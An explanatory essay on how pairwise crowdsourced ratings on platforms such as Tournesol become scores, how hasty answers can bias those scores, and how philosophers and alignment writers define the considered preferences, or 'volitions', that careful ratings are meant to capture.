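# Volitions and revealed preferences: telling considered judgments from hasty ones in crowdsourced ratings

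## What do people report when they compare two items, and how does it become a score?

Many online services show people two items and ask which is better. Software turns the answers into a score for each item, and the scores help decide which videos a site recommends or which replies a chatbot learns to give. Developers now fine-tune language models on such comparisons (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*). Some people answer in a hurry and would not stand by their answers on reflection. Some researchers use "volition" for what a person would prefer to prefer, as opposed to what they prefer by instinct, and "volition learning" for trying to infer volitions from data.

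Suppose a rater, meaning a person who submits comparisons, has watched two YouTube videos. One shows a cat repeatedly falling into a bathtub, and the other shows a mathematician proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. On a website that displays the two side by side, she uses a slider to indicate which one the site should recommend more widely. After two seconds, she drags it halfway towards the cat video. If she had thought about it for a few minutes, she might have dragged it towards the proof.

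We usually find out what somebody prefers by observing their choices or by asking them. A revealed preference is the ranking that would explain what the person chose. If a rater watches cat videos every evening and gives up on mathematics videos after a minute, her viewing history reveals a preference for cat videos. A stated preference is the ranking a person reports when asked, and the same rater might well put mathematics first in a survey.

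Her answer on the website has features of both stated and revealed preferences. It resembles a stated preference because she is answering a question and does not have to sit through the video she picks. The question is also about what other people should see, which her own viewing history would not settle. But she never writes down a ranking. She picks between two videos, and a statistical model infers the ranking that best explains her picks, much as an analyst would do with purchases or clicks. Her pick also has consequences, because it changes what the site recommends. A database of comparisons therefore differs from both a record of what people consume and a survey of their settled opinions, but it can have the weaknesses of either.

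### Tournesol

The example describes a real website, Tournesol, an open-source platform where raters compare YouTube videos. Its best-known founder is Lê-Nguyên Hoang, a science YouTuber who worked at the Swiss university EPFL. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, he said that he and a few friends spent a year building the platform in their spare time and set up a nonprofit association in April 2021 to support it. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) argued in *Tournesol* that recommendation algorithms learn from whatever data they get, so anyone who can plant data can steer them. As a remedy, they proposed a large public database of human judgments from verified accounts.

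Tournesol is still active and updated its Firefox extension on 7 May 2026. The extension shows the platform's recommendations on the YouTube home page and lets raters compare videos they have just watched. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues found that a few raters had supplied most of the comparisons and that the majority had supplied very few. Raters also mostly compared videos they already thought worth recommending, so light entertainment would have been rare.

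The slider is the central part of the interface. In the 2021 version it ran from 0, for "the left video is far better", to 100, for "the right video is far better", with 50 for no difference. The platform later settled on 21 positions, ten on each side of a midpoint. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, describe 21 as a compromise between finer answers and a short list of options. In their simulations, the model recovered the true scores more accurately with more positions, but each added position helped less.

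Hoang and colleagues worried that if Tournesol asked for marks out of five, raters would overuse the ends of the scale and one person's four would not mean the same as another's. For example, a mathematics video reviewed only by very rigorous people may get a worse mark for reliability than a video on another topic whose reviewers are easy to please. A comparison avoids part of this problem, because the same person judges both videos by the same standard. But two Tournesol raters who had judged similar videos still used the slider in drastically different ways, with one staying close to the middle and the other going for the extremes.

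By default the rater answers a single question, whether the site should largely recommend the video. She can open nine more criteria if she wants to:

- reliable and not misleading
- important and actionable
- engaging and thought-provoking
- encourages better habits
- clear and pedagogical
- layman-friendly
- diversity and inclusion
- resilience to backfiring risks (whether the video is safe to show to all sorts of viewers)
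- entertaining and relaxing

The cat would presumably win on the last of these and lose on "clear and pedagogical", and the software fits each criterion separately. The default question leaves the rater to weigh all the criteria herself. Hoang and colleagues kept it as the only default because they did not want to overwhelm newcomers. They expected most raters to go by the names of the other nine criteria rather than read the longer definitions. That seems right, so two raters who disagree on a criterion may simply have interpreted its name differently.

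The 2021 version also let raters say how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 3. A confidence of 0 had the same effect as skipping the criterion. The learning algorithm used at the time took confidence into account to estimate each rater's own scores and to set her influence on the overall scores. A rater who knew she was guessing could therefore make her guess count for less. This helps only when people notice and admit that they are being hasty, and someone who answers in two seconds may feel sure.

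### From one answer to a score

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which builds on work by Ernst Zermelo from 1929. Each item has an unknown score, and the chance that a rater picks one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Let t be the cat video's score minus the mathematics video's score. Then

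P(the rater picks the cat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

where e is about 2.718. With equal scores the chance is 50%. If the cat is one point ahead, it is 73%; at two points it is 88%, and at three points 95%. Put another way, each additional point multiplies the odds by e. The model leaves room for inconsistency: a rater for whom the cat is one point ahead will still pick the mathematics about one time in four. To estimate the scores, the software looks for the values that make the answers it has received most probable.

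This version handles only wins and losses, whereas Tournesol's slider also records how strong the preference is. The answer, r, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when it favours the first item, here the cat. Five steps out of ten towards the cat is r = 0.5, and five steps towards the mathematics is r = −0.5. The 2021 paper is inconsistent about the sign of r. In its text, r = 1 means "the first video is better", but its loss function (the quantity the software minimises) is ln(1 + e^(tr)), which is small when t and r have opposite signs. The formula fits the slider of that time, on which high numbers favoured the right-hand video. The 2025 paper by Fageot and colleagues consistently uses positive r for the first item.

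Whichever sign is used, the 2021 formula had a worse problem, which Hoang and colleagues themselves pointed out. If the rater leaves the slider in the middle, r = 0 and the loss is ln 2 for every value of t, so her answer has no effect on the scores. It should pull the two videos' scores together, because she is reporting that they are about equally worth recommending.

The generalised Bradley–Terry model of 2023 repairs this. It gives the probability of each slider position r as

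p(r) ∝ f(r) · e^(rt)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to" and f, the "root law", describes how raters would answer if the two items were equally good. The designer of a platform has to choose f, and the rest of the model follows from that choice. According to the 2023 paper, Tournesol's pipeline used the simplest option, a uniform f, under which every slider position is equally likely for two equally good videos. As a description of people this is hard to believe, since most raters would surely stay near the middle when they see no difference. It does keep the mathematics simple. The average answer for a score difference t comes out as

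average r = coth t − 1/t

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. The curve passes through zero at t = 0 and flattens out towards 1 and −1 at the two ends. The old reading of a one-point gap also survives. Adding up the probabilities of all positions on the cat's side of the slider gives 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) again, so a lead of one point still means a 73% chance that the answer leans towards the cat.

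With only one comparison, the best-fitting t is the value for which the average answer equals the one the rater gave. For r = 0.5, solving coth t − 1/t = 0.5 gives t ≈ 1.80. Her two-second answer therefore puts the cat 1.80 points ahead, which corresponds to an 86% chance that she would favor the cat if she answered again.

The model also includes a prior, an assumption about the scores before any data arrive. This prior is a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance σ² that the designer picks. It pulls every score towards zero, and its effect on a single comparison is large. The last column of the table uses σ² = 1, a value Fageot and colleagues use in their simulations.

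| Strength of the answer for the cat, out of 10 | Fitted lead without the prior | Fitted lead with σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 1.11 |
| 10 | no finite value | 1.24 |

The prior keeps a single extreme answer from making the score difference infinite. If a rater's first answer puts the slider all the way at one end, the two videos' scores move about 1.2 points apart, and the gap grows much further only if more answers favor the same video.

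After the first comparison, the effect of a new answer depends on how far it is from the answer the current scores predict. If the cat is already 1.80 ahead, the predicted answer is 0.5, and another answer of 0.5 changes nothing. A 7 out of 10 would raise the cat's score, and a 3 out of 10 would lower it even though it still favours the cat. Answers and predictions both lie between −1 and 1, so the gap between them is at most 2, and with the prior in place this limits how much one comparison can change a rater's scores. In their 2023 paper, Fageot and colleagues prove such a limit for every model of this family whose answers have a maximum strength. They had slips of the finger in mind, which they call extremely common online, but the limit applies equally to careful answers.

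They also prove that the scores are monotone: if a rater changes an existing answer to favour the cat more strongly, the cat's score goes up. Many widely used models lack this property. In their 2025 paper, Fageot and colleagues give a small example that can be applied to the two videos. Suppose a model represents each video by a single feature, with the value 1 for the cat and 2 for the mathematics, and computes a video's score by multiplying that feature by a weight. A comparison that favours the cat lowers the weight, because the cat has the lower value. The cat's score equals the weight, so it falls too. The generalised Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by giving every video its own separate score. As a result, it cannot estimate the score of a video that nobody has compared, and gives it a zero.

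### From one rater to everybody

Each of these scores belongs to a single rater, but the platform needs one score per video. A plain average would let anyone with extreme scores move the result as far as they liked. The 2021 version of Tournesol therefore used a penalty proportional to the distance between each rater's score for a video and the video's overall score. Under this penalty, a rater who places the cat a hundred points above the overall score pulls it no harder than one who places the cat a single point above, and with many active raters the overall score settles at the median of the individual scores. A rater's pull grew with the number of times she had compared the video, reaching half of the maximum at three comparisons and three quarters at nine. Solidago, the open-source software that now does this work, first assigns voting rights, using trusted email domains and raters'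 vouching for one another. It then fits the generalised model to each rater's comparisons and rescales the results so that timid and bold users of the slider become comparable. Finally, it combines the rescaled scores by a method that again limits how far any one account can shift the result.

These limits protect the scores against fake accounts and fanatics, but much less against a crowd of honest people in a hurry. If most raters spend two seconds on the cat and rate it slightly higher, the median rater has done so too, even though no one has exceeded her share of influence.

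Tournesol records response times and slider movements, but Solidago's inputs do not include them, so Solidago cannot treat quick answers differently. Its inputs cover who the raters are, who vouches for whom, and what each rater answered. In the generalised model, a comparison consists of the first item, the second item and the answer r, so the model treats a hasty answer and a considered one the same if they have the same r.

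Suppose the rater later thinks the comparison over and this time moves the slider five steps towards the mathematics video. Given both answers, the model fits a difference of zero, as if she could not tell the videos apart. If she had given the quick answer three times and the careful one once, the model without the prior would score the cat video 0.78 points higher.

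## Why might a quick comparison misreport what the rater thinks?

Suppose 100 raters compare a clickbait video with a sober documentary. Seventy are in a hurry and pick the clickbait 80% of the time, while the other thirty think it over and pick it 10% of the time. On average the clickbait gets 56 votes from the hasty raters and 3 from the careful ones, so it wins 59 to 41. The Bradley–Terry model turns that into a lead of 0.36 points. The model would put the clickbait 2.20 points behind if it used only the careful raters' answers.

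Adding more raters does not help, because the hasty raters have a shared bias, meaning that their mistakes mostly go in the same direction. In a crowd of 100, the documentary wins or ties by chance about one time in a hundred, and in a crowd of 10,000 with the same habits it almost never does. Random error, by contrast, differs from rater to rater. If the seventy hasty raters in the crowd of 100 tossed coins instead, the clickbait would get about 38 votes and lose.

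Random error still makes the gap between videos look too small. With the coin-tossers in the crowd, the documentary rightly leads, but by 0.49 points instead of 2.20. This matters when some videos attract more hasty raters than others, because those videos' scores shrink more. A very good video that people judge in a hurry can then drop below a fairly good one that people judge with care.

A quick comparison can go wrong in at least five ways. The rater may skip looking at the items, settle for the first acceptable answer, react to surface features, lack information, or fail to consider what happens if a site shows the video to millions of people. Some of these problems cause random error, and others cause a bias that raters share.

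### Not looking

Most of the figures on people who barely look at what they are rating or working on come from paid crowdwork. Hedderich and Oulasvirta (2024) list several in *Explaining crowdworker behaviour through computational rationality*. One team removed 51% of its workers because it suspected them of malicious answers. Another, which had asked for translations, suspected about 15% of its workers of submitting random or similarly worthless text and a further 10% of pasting in Google Translate output. Both teams' figures are from 2014. The rates are probably lower on a site like Tournesol, because its volunteers are unpaid.

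Someone who clicks without looking adds random error if the site shuffles which item appears on the left. Without shuffling, if many raters habitually click on the left, their ratings will be biased towards whatever the site puts there.

Many raters look at part of what is in front of them and neglect the rest. Measuring this requires knowing what people really want, so Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, gave everything on offer a known monetary value. Participants repeatedly chose between a sure sum with a lottery attached and a bundle of three coins and three coloured boxes, whose values added up to a payment. With equal attention to everything, an extra dollar in a box would have affected their choices as much as an extra dollar in a coin, but their choices responded between 25% and 89% less to the other attributes than to the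 most influential one. Participants who could correctly say what every coin and box was worth showed nearly the same distortion.

Conlon describes the choice with a formula. The value a person perceives in an option is

u = Σ v_k · [θ_k · â_k + (1 − θ_k) · ā_k]

where the sum runs over the attributes k. Here v_k is how much she cares about an attribute, â_k is the level she believes it has, and θ_k is her attention to it, from 0 to 1. The last term, ā_k, is the default she falls back on when she does not attend. She might fall back on a reasonable guess, such as the average level. Conlon's results pointed to a default of zero, so a neglected attribute simply drops out of the decision.

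Suppose a rater values the cat video at 3 points for entertainment and 0 for importance, and the mathematics proof at 1 and 4. With full attention, she scores the proof 5 and the cat video 3, and under the Bradley–Terry model she picks the cat video 12% of the time. If she gives importance only a quarter of full attention, the proof's total falls to 2 and she picks the cat video 73% of the time, even though her values have not changed. When other raters neglect importance in the same way, as Conlon's average participant neglected particular coins and boxes, their mistakes do not cancel out.

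Reminders may not fix this, because reminding people of one attribute can make them give less weight to the others. In Conlon's experiment, some participants began to receive messages stating the value of one attribute, which most of them already knew. Their choices then responded 69% more strongly to that attribute and about 10% less to the others, and the losses added up to three quarters of the gain. Estimating from these choices how much people valued boxes relative to coins would have given 31% when the message described a coin and 147% when it described a box, while the true figure was 100%. Asking raters to judge whether a video is "clear and pedagogical" presumably also makes clarity count for more and everything else for less.

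### Settling for an answer

A rater may also look at both items properly but stop at the first answer that seems good enough, a habit known as satisficing. Hedderich and Oulasvirta regard it as a sensible response to incentives. They built a simulated worker that learns by trial and error to get the best return on its effort. It answered negligently when nothing deterred low effort. It became diligent, as human workers also tend to do, when the simulated employer hid questions with known answers among the real ones and blocked workers who failed them. A volunteer who compares videos faces no such threat, and because her answer is one among many, spending another minute on it would change the score very little.

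The kind of error depends on how people choose when they stop deliberating early. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) describes three neighbours choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, and the other two have no preference. If each has to name one option, the other two may both happen to say "playground", which then wins although nobody prefers it. If they choose by tossing a coin, this is random error, and with 300 neighbours in the same proportions the trees would win comfortably. But if everyone without a preference names the first option on the form, the playground wins by 200 to 100 when it is listed first.

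Ties of this sort are common. Gerasimou let 138 people choose as many options as they liked from menus of gift cards, under rules that gave them no reason to pick several unless they liked them equally. On menus with two options, they took both 16% of the time. Of the 100 people whose choices came closest to a consistent ranking, 83% had at least one tie in that ranking. Tournesol's slider records ties better than a forced choice would, because a rater can leave it in the middle. But the middle is also the easiest answer for a rater who hasn't decided. The generalised Bradley–Terry model, unlike Tournesol's 2021 formula, counts that answer as evidence that the two videos are about equally good.

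### Surface features

A hurried rater may respond to something she would not count as a reason, such as a thumbnail, a confident tone or the name of whoever recommends the item. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of names by asking 981 people to choose four films from 42 recommended by strangers. Each stranger was randomly given a name that suggested a race and a gender. To vary time pressure, the study gave some participants five minutes, told them this was not much, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. Others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty.

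Participants picked films recommended by people outside their own group about 18% of the time. They were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender's name suggested their own group, and 3.1 points more likely when rushed. The 3.1 points were clearly distinguishable from zero and the 1.4 points were borderline, but that does not show that the two figures differ from each other, so Agan and colleagues claim too much when they conclude that the name mattered only under time pressure. In a second experiment with 753 white men, the preference was 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 with it, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero.

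The researchers then trained recommendation algorithms on the choices. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the others, compared with about 1 position for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9. An algorithm averages away many individual quirks, which makes a small group difference easier to see, and ranking can then enlarge it. This does not explain why the rushed men in the second experiment produced the more biased ranking, even though their measured bias was slightly smaller than that of the unhurried men. Chance may explain it, since it was unclear whether either group was biased at all.

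In *Automating Automaticity*, a trial registration that shares the paper's title, Agan (2025) planned two larger experiments using the same film task, each with 1,600 white men. One has a five-minute rush and the other a one-minute rush. The registration had no results when it was last updated in July 2025. According to the registration, the smallest difference between conditions that the design can reliably detect is 2.1 points. The difference in the earlier experiment was 1.7 points, so if that is the real size of the effect, the five-minute version could easily miss it.

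Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook, asking 662 American users how much they wanted to see the posts in their News Feed. The feed learns from fairly automatic scrolling and clicking, and it ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher even when users wanted the posts equally. The audit found no detectable bias of this kind in People You May Know, where users report choosing more deliberately. The pattern was the same for Hindus and Muslims in India. This fits the idea that automatic choices carry more bias, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so the audit does not show that haste is the cause.

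Raters from different groups who each favor their own are biased in different directions, so much of that bias would cancel in an evenly mixed crowd, but online crowds are rarely evenly mixed. Hoang and colleagues expected tech-savvy young men to be overrepresented on Tournesol, which would tilt the scores toward their preferences. A shocking thumbnail is worse because it presumably attracts nearly everyone, so its effect would not cancel even in an evenly mixed crowd.

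### Missing information, and millions of viewers

A rater who has just watched the documentary may not know that it misquotes its main source. The raters have all watched the same video, so they mostly lack the same fact, and their mistakes don't partly cancel as they would if each rater lacked a different one. Hoang and colleagues worried about subjects such as vaccination and climate change, where misconceptions are widespread, and considered giving experts more votes on the reliability of videos in their own field.

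The Marquis de Condorcet studied a related problem in the eighteenth century. If voters decide independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. But if each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. A majority of 101 voters is then right about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than once in a thousand. If a platform responds to errors about vaccines by recruiting more raters with the same misconception, its score becomes more precise but no more accurate.

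Telling people a fact they are missing can have the opposite of the expected effect, because it also draws their attention to what the fact is about. Participants in Conlon's experiment thought they had a 27% chance of winning the lottery, when the true chance was close to 10%. Telling some of them the true odds should have made the option that included the lottery less attractive, but they chose it 5.1 percentage points more often. The message had reminded them of a prize they had been neglecting, and this outweighed the bad news. A message that described the lottery without giving the odds raised the share choosing that option by 9.1 points, so learning the odds did lower demand compared with a reminder alone. A warning label on a video might similarly draw attention to the video.

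Hoang and colleagues expected that many Tournesol raters would not think through the side effects of recommending a video to a huge audience, though they had not measured this. Suppose one in 100,000 viewers of a funny stunt video will copy the stunt and get hurt. A rater and her friends watch it and see nothing wrong, but if the site shows it to five million people, about fifty of them get hurt. Raters who ask themselves whether they enjoyed the video all overlook this harm, so they share the same bias. Haste is only part of the cause, since someone can think about a video for ten minutes without considering the other viewers.

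### How often people contradict themselves

Asking the same person the same question again can show how much of the error is random. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Their larger study analysed 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each session. Six of the comparisons were repeated, with the patients sometimes swapped from left to right and their characteristics in a new order. People departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on the three easy comparisons, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three that divided the group.

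Haste does not seem to explain these reversals. When Boerstler and colleagues dropped every answer given in under nine seconds, people were no more consistent. Misclicks cannot explain many of the reversals either. After each choice, a window named the patient who was about to get the kidney and let participants go back, which they did in fewer than 2% of cases. Reversals were most common when a person's other answers suggested that she gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversals are expected when two scores are close, however careful the rater is.

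Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*. The 404 people they analysed, who had all completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check, still departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Some also seemed to change how they decided. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session, a person's models agreed somewhat less the further apart the sessions were. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, which may have been because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Lambert points to a similar problem with chatbots in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from human feedback. People who label many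 answers in a row change their preferences as they go, but models are trained on their labels as if each comparison were independent of the last.

Repeating a comparison is a seriously limited test of quality because it detects random error and changes of mind but not consistent bias. A rater who always neglects the same attribute, or is always drawn to the same kind of thumbnail, will give the same answer each time. In the opening example, the hasty raters pick the clickbait with 80% consistency. A platform that kept only its most consistent raters could end up with the most biased ones.

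### The standard repairs

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will get right. Boerstler and colleagues included patients whose lives a transplant would shorten by ten years, and assumed that no attentive person would give them the kidney. In the later study, 183 of 1,410 participants (13%) failed at least one check. Checks like these catch inattentive people but do little about the other four causes. Conlon's best-informed participants could have passed any quiz on the values of the coins and boxes, but they still neglected some of them when they chose.

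Platforms also hide gold-standard questions, whose answers they already know, among the real ones. This works well for labelling photographs but is harder when people compare things with no agreed answer. Lambert gives the example of choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. A platform could have its own staff decide, but then raters would score well by agreeing with the staff.

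Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that needs no known answers. They had in mind several clinicians who assess the same patients and sometimes disagree. For each rater, the method estimates how often she gives each possible answer when a particular answer is true. With only two answers, we can simplify this to a single accuracy p, the chance that she is right. The software begins by taking the majority answer to each question as the truth and works out how often each rater agrees with it. It then estimates the truth again, giving each rater's vote a weight of

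ln(p / (1 − p))

and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A rater with 80% accuracy gets a weight of 1.39. A coin-tosser gets zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, so her vote for one answer counts as evidence for the other.

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen, Paul Bennett, Kevyn Collins-Thompson and Eric Horvitz introduced in 2013, brings the same idea to comparisons. It adds a reliability η_k for each rater k to the Bradley–Terry model:

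P(rater k picks i over j) = η_k · e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) + (1 − η_k) · e^(s_j) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

where s_i and s_j are the scores of the two items. With η_k = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A rater with η_k = 0.5 picks each item half the time whatever the scores, and one with η_k = 0 behaves as if she reversed every answer. The software estimates the reliabilities and the scores together, so an unreliable rater has less influence without anyone having to identify her beforehand.

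Both methods assume that raters who know the truth tend to agree and that mistakes are independent. Suppose our 100 raters judge many pairs of a clickbait video and a documentary, and their habits stay the same throughout. If the 70 hasty raters choose at random, the majority picks the documentary in nearly every pair. The hasty raters agree with the majority half the time and get a weight of zero, while the careful raters agree with it 90% of the time. The method of Dawid and Skene then correctly relies on the careful raters alone.

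If the hasty raters lean towards clickbait, the majority favours clickbait in nearly every pair. The hasty raters agree with the majority 80% of the time and the careful raters 10%. Even a simple scheme that weights each vote by the rater's rate of agreement raises clickbait's share of the vote from 59% to 76%. The method of Dawid and Skene gives the careful raters a negative weight, so their votes against clickbait count in its favour. The table shows the results for both crowds, and its Crowd-BT rows give the smallest score gap that reproduces both groups' answers exactly.

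| | Hasty raters toss coins | Hasty raters pick clickbait 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait's share, equal votes | 38% | 59% |
| Clickbait's share, votes weighted by agreement | 33% | 76% |
| Crowd-BT reliability of hasty raters | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Crowd-BT reliability of careful raters | 1 | 0 |
| Clickbait's lead under Crowd-BT | −2.20 | +2.20 |

In the right-hand column, Crowd-BT estimates a gap of the same size as the one the careful raters' answers imply, but with the opposite sign. A second solution fits the same answers equally well, and it puts the documentary 2.20 points ahead and gives the careful raters a reliability of 1 and the hasty ones 0.125. Choosing between the two requires a further assumption, and designers usually assume that most raters do better than chance. Here most raters are hasty, so that assumption selects the wrong solution. To select the right one, the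 platform would need evidence other than the answers themselves about which raters had been careful.

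## What is a volition?

A platform's designers need to know what a careful answer is supposed to reveal before they look for evidence that a rater was careful. It is sometimes called the rater's volition, but writers use that word in quite different senses. A rater who thinks for ten minutes, one who has all the facts and one who wishes she had better taste may each have a volition in one writer's sense but not in another's.

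### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) argues in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* that persons differ from other creatures that have desires because they care which of their desires they act on. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch a cat video. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves someone to act, and a second-order volition is the wish for a particular desire to be one's will.

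Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a volition is a physician who treats drug addicts. The physician thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving felt like, so he wants to crave the drug. He doesn't want to take it, and might even arrange things so he couldn't. A YouTube viewer might likewise wish she enjoyed mathematics, because her friends do, without wanting to spend an evening on it.

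Frankfurt then compares two addicts. One hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires but does not care which of them he acts on. The wanton need not be stupid or impulsive and may plan carefully how to get the drug, so someone can deliberate without having a volition. Frankfurt also allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, so a volition in his sense can be as hasty as a slider rating made in two seconds.

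Frankfurt also holds that someone can normally want a desire to move her only if she already has that desire. If the viewer who wishes she liked mathematics feels no pull at all towards the mathematics video, she cannot have a volition to act on that pull, and can only wish that she felt it.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is just one more desire competing in an inner conflict, and that a person might be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. Frankfurt had seen that one could keep asking about desires of ever higher orders. He replied that a person who commits herself decisively to one desire thereby settles the questions about all the higher orders. Watson thought this arbitrary, because it does not explain why that commitment belongs to the person more than her other desires do. That seems right, and if decisive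 commitment is what matters, a person could commit herself directly to a course of action without forming any desire about her desires.

In Watson's view, people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and their preferences among their own desires follow from the answer. He takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that she would say make for a good, fulfilling and defensible life, when calm and not deceiving herself. This suits ratings better than Frankfurt's version, because Tournesol asks which video the site should recommend, and a rater can answer that without any opinion about her own desires.

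Watson also noticed that a desire can make a person sincerely judge something worthwhile, and that the person takes this judgment back once the desire has gone. Tournesol's browser extension invites people to compare videos they have just watched, which is presumably when this influence is strongest.

### What Fred would have chosen

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of artificial intelligence, used "volition" in a different sense. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked what goal designers should give to a machine far more capable than any human. He began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, and Yudkowsky applies the word "volition" to the sense in which Fred wants box B. The example involves no second-order desire, since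 Fred is content to want the diamond and only lacks the knowledge of which box it is in.

Yudkowsky describes what is wrong with handing over box A in several ways. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, he would later wish he had chosen the other box, and he would have chosen differently if he had known where the diamond was. All of these are true in the box example, but with videos one can be true without the others. A rater who watches the mathematics video on a site's recommendation may be bored by it and still later think the site was right to recommend it.

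The full proposal goes well beyond missing facts to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky's example for thinking faster is someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, he would prefer a simpler method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. The example for being more the people we wished we were is Fred, who decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts others, but he actually hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

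He also wanted the extrapolation to include how people influence one another as they mature, and the machine to act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Nick Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) presents the approach as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine. The machine would instead have to find out which goals people would, on reflection, want it to have. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, this is a target for a superintelligence that its makers already know how to direct, and nobody should attempt it with a first AI. A website that ranks videos needs a much less ambitious target.

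Three rough quantities from Yudkowsky's essay are useful even at that scale. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If a rater, after reflection, would have a 60% chance of favoring the mathematics video and a 40% chance of favoring the cat, her volition has a lot of spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would complain about whichever video she was shown. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, at a medium distance she would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend should stop where the friend would readily agree, since humans extrapolate badly and like to meddle.

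### Hoang's two videos

The example of the cat video and the mathematics video comes from Hoang's *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (2020, first posted in 2018). Alignment here means making an algorithm's goals fit what people want. Hoang observes that someone might prefer to watch a cat video but "prefer to prefer" mathematics videos. He takes the word "volition" from Yudkowsky, although "prefer to prefer" has the structure of Frankfurt's second-order desires.

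Hoang's meaning of "volition" shifts over three consecutive paragraphs, from what people would prefer if they had more information and thought more deeply, to what they would prefer to prefer, to what much wiser versions of themselves would want. He considers these wiser versions because views on slavery, homosexuality and discrimination against women have changed enormously, so he argues that some of today's intuitions will probably look as wrong as those older views do now. He sees volition learning mostly as predicting how an alternative version of a person would answer, but nobody can check such a prediction until it is clear which version it is about.

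### Four meanings and four raters

Frankfurt, Yudkowsky and Hoang between them use or suggest four meanings of "volition": a preference about one's preferences, a judgment made slowly, a judgment made with full information, or the judgment of an improved self. The difference hardly matters for most ratings, because an answer that fits one meaning will fit the others, but it does matter for raters like these four.

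| The answer | Does the rater want to be moved by the preference behind it? | Was it slow? | Was it fully informed? | Would an improved self give it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After twenty minutes' thought, a rater ranks a documentary first, unaware that it misquotes its main source | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A number theorist rejects a faulty proof in two seconds | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A video maker who knows he is envious, and hates it, still ranks a rival's excellent video last after an hour | No | Yes | Yes | No |
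| A man who is ashamed of loving cat videos ranks them below a lecture in which he sees no merit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the improvement |

The rater with the documentary did everything one could ask of her, but she lacked a fact that nobody had told her. More time would not help her, just as it would not help Fred work out which box held the diamond. The number theorist's judgment is quick, but that alone does not make it a bad one. She has spent years learning to spot this kind of error and would be happy to rely on that training. A platform that equated volitions with slow judgments would discard the number theorist's answer and keep the documentary rater's.

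The envious video maker using a rating slider is like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who acts on a desire he does not want to act on. He knows every relevant fact, including that he is envious, and has thought for an hour, but envy still determines his rating. The rating passes tests of how long he thought and how much he knew, but fails a test of whether he wants to act on the motive behind it. An improved version of him, free of envy, would not give that rating either.

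The ashamed man is a harder case. He really wishes he had other tastes, he has thought about it, and he knows that cat videos do no harm. By Frankfurt's definition, he has a volition against them. Yet his answer misrepresents what he thinks of the two videos, since he sees nothing good in the lecture. Watson explains this with the example of someone brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong, who may feel guilty at the thought of it yet see no justification for staying married. The guilt comes from upbringing and is not a judgment about what to do. If the man's shame is of this kind, a platform that ranked cat videos lower on his behalf would be following his friends' sneers rather than his values.

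Suppose a man loves cat videos and is ashamed of it. Asking what an improved version of him would want doesn't tell us his volition, because he could be improved in different ways. The man he wishes he were doesn't love cat videos, but a wiser version of him might still love them and no longer be ashamed. Yudkowsky would ask which of his desires the man wants his volition to take into account, but the man's shame would influence his answer, including whether he thinks the shame should count.

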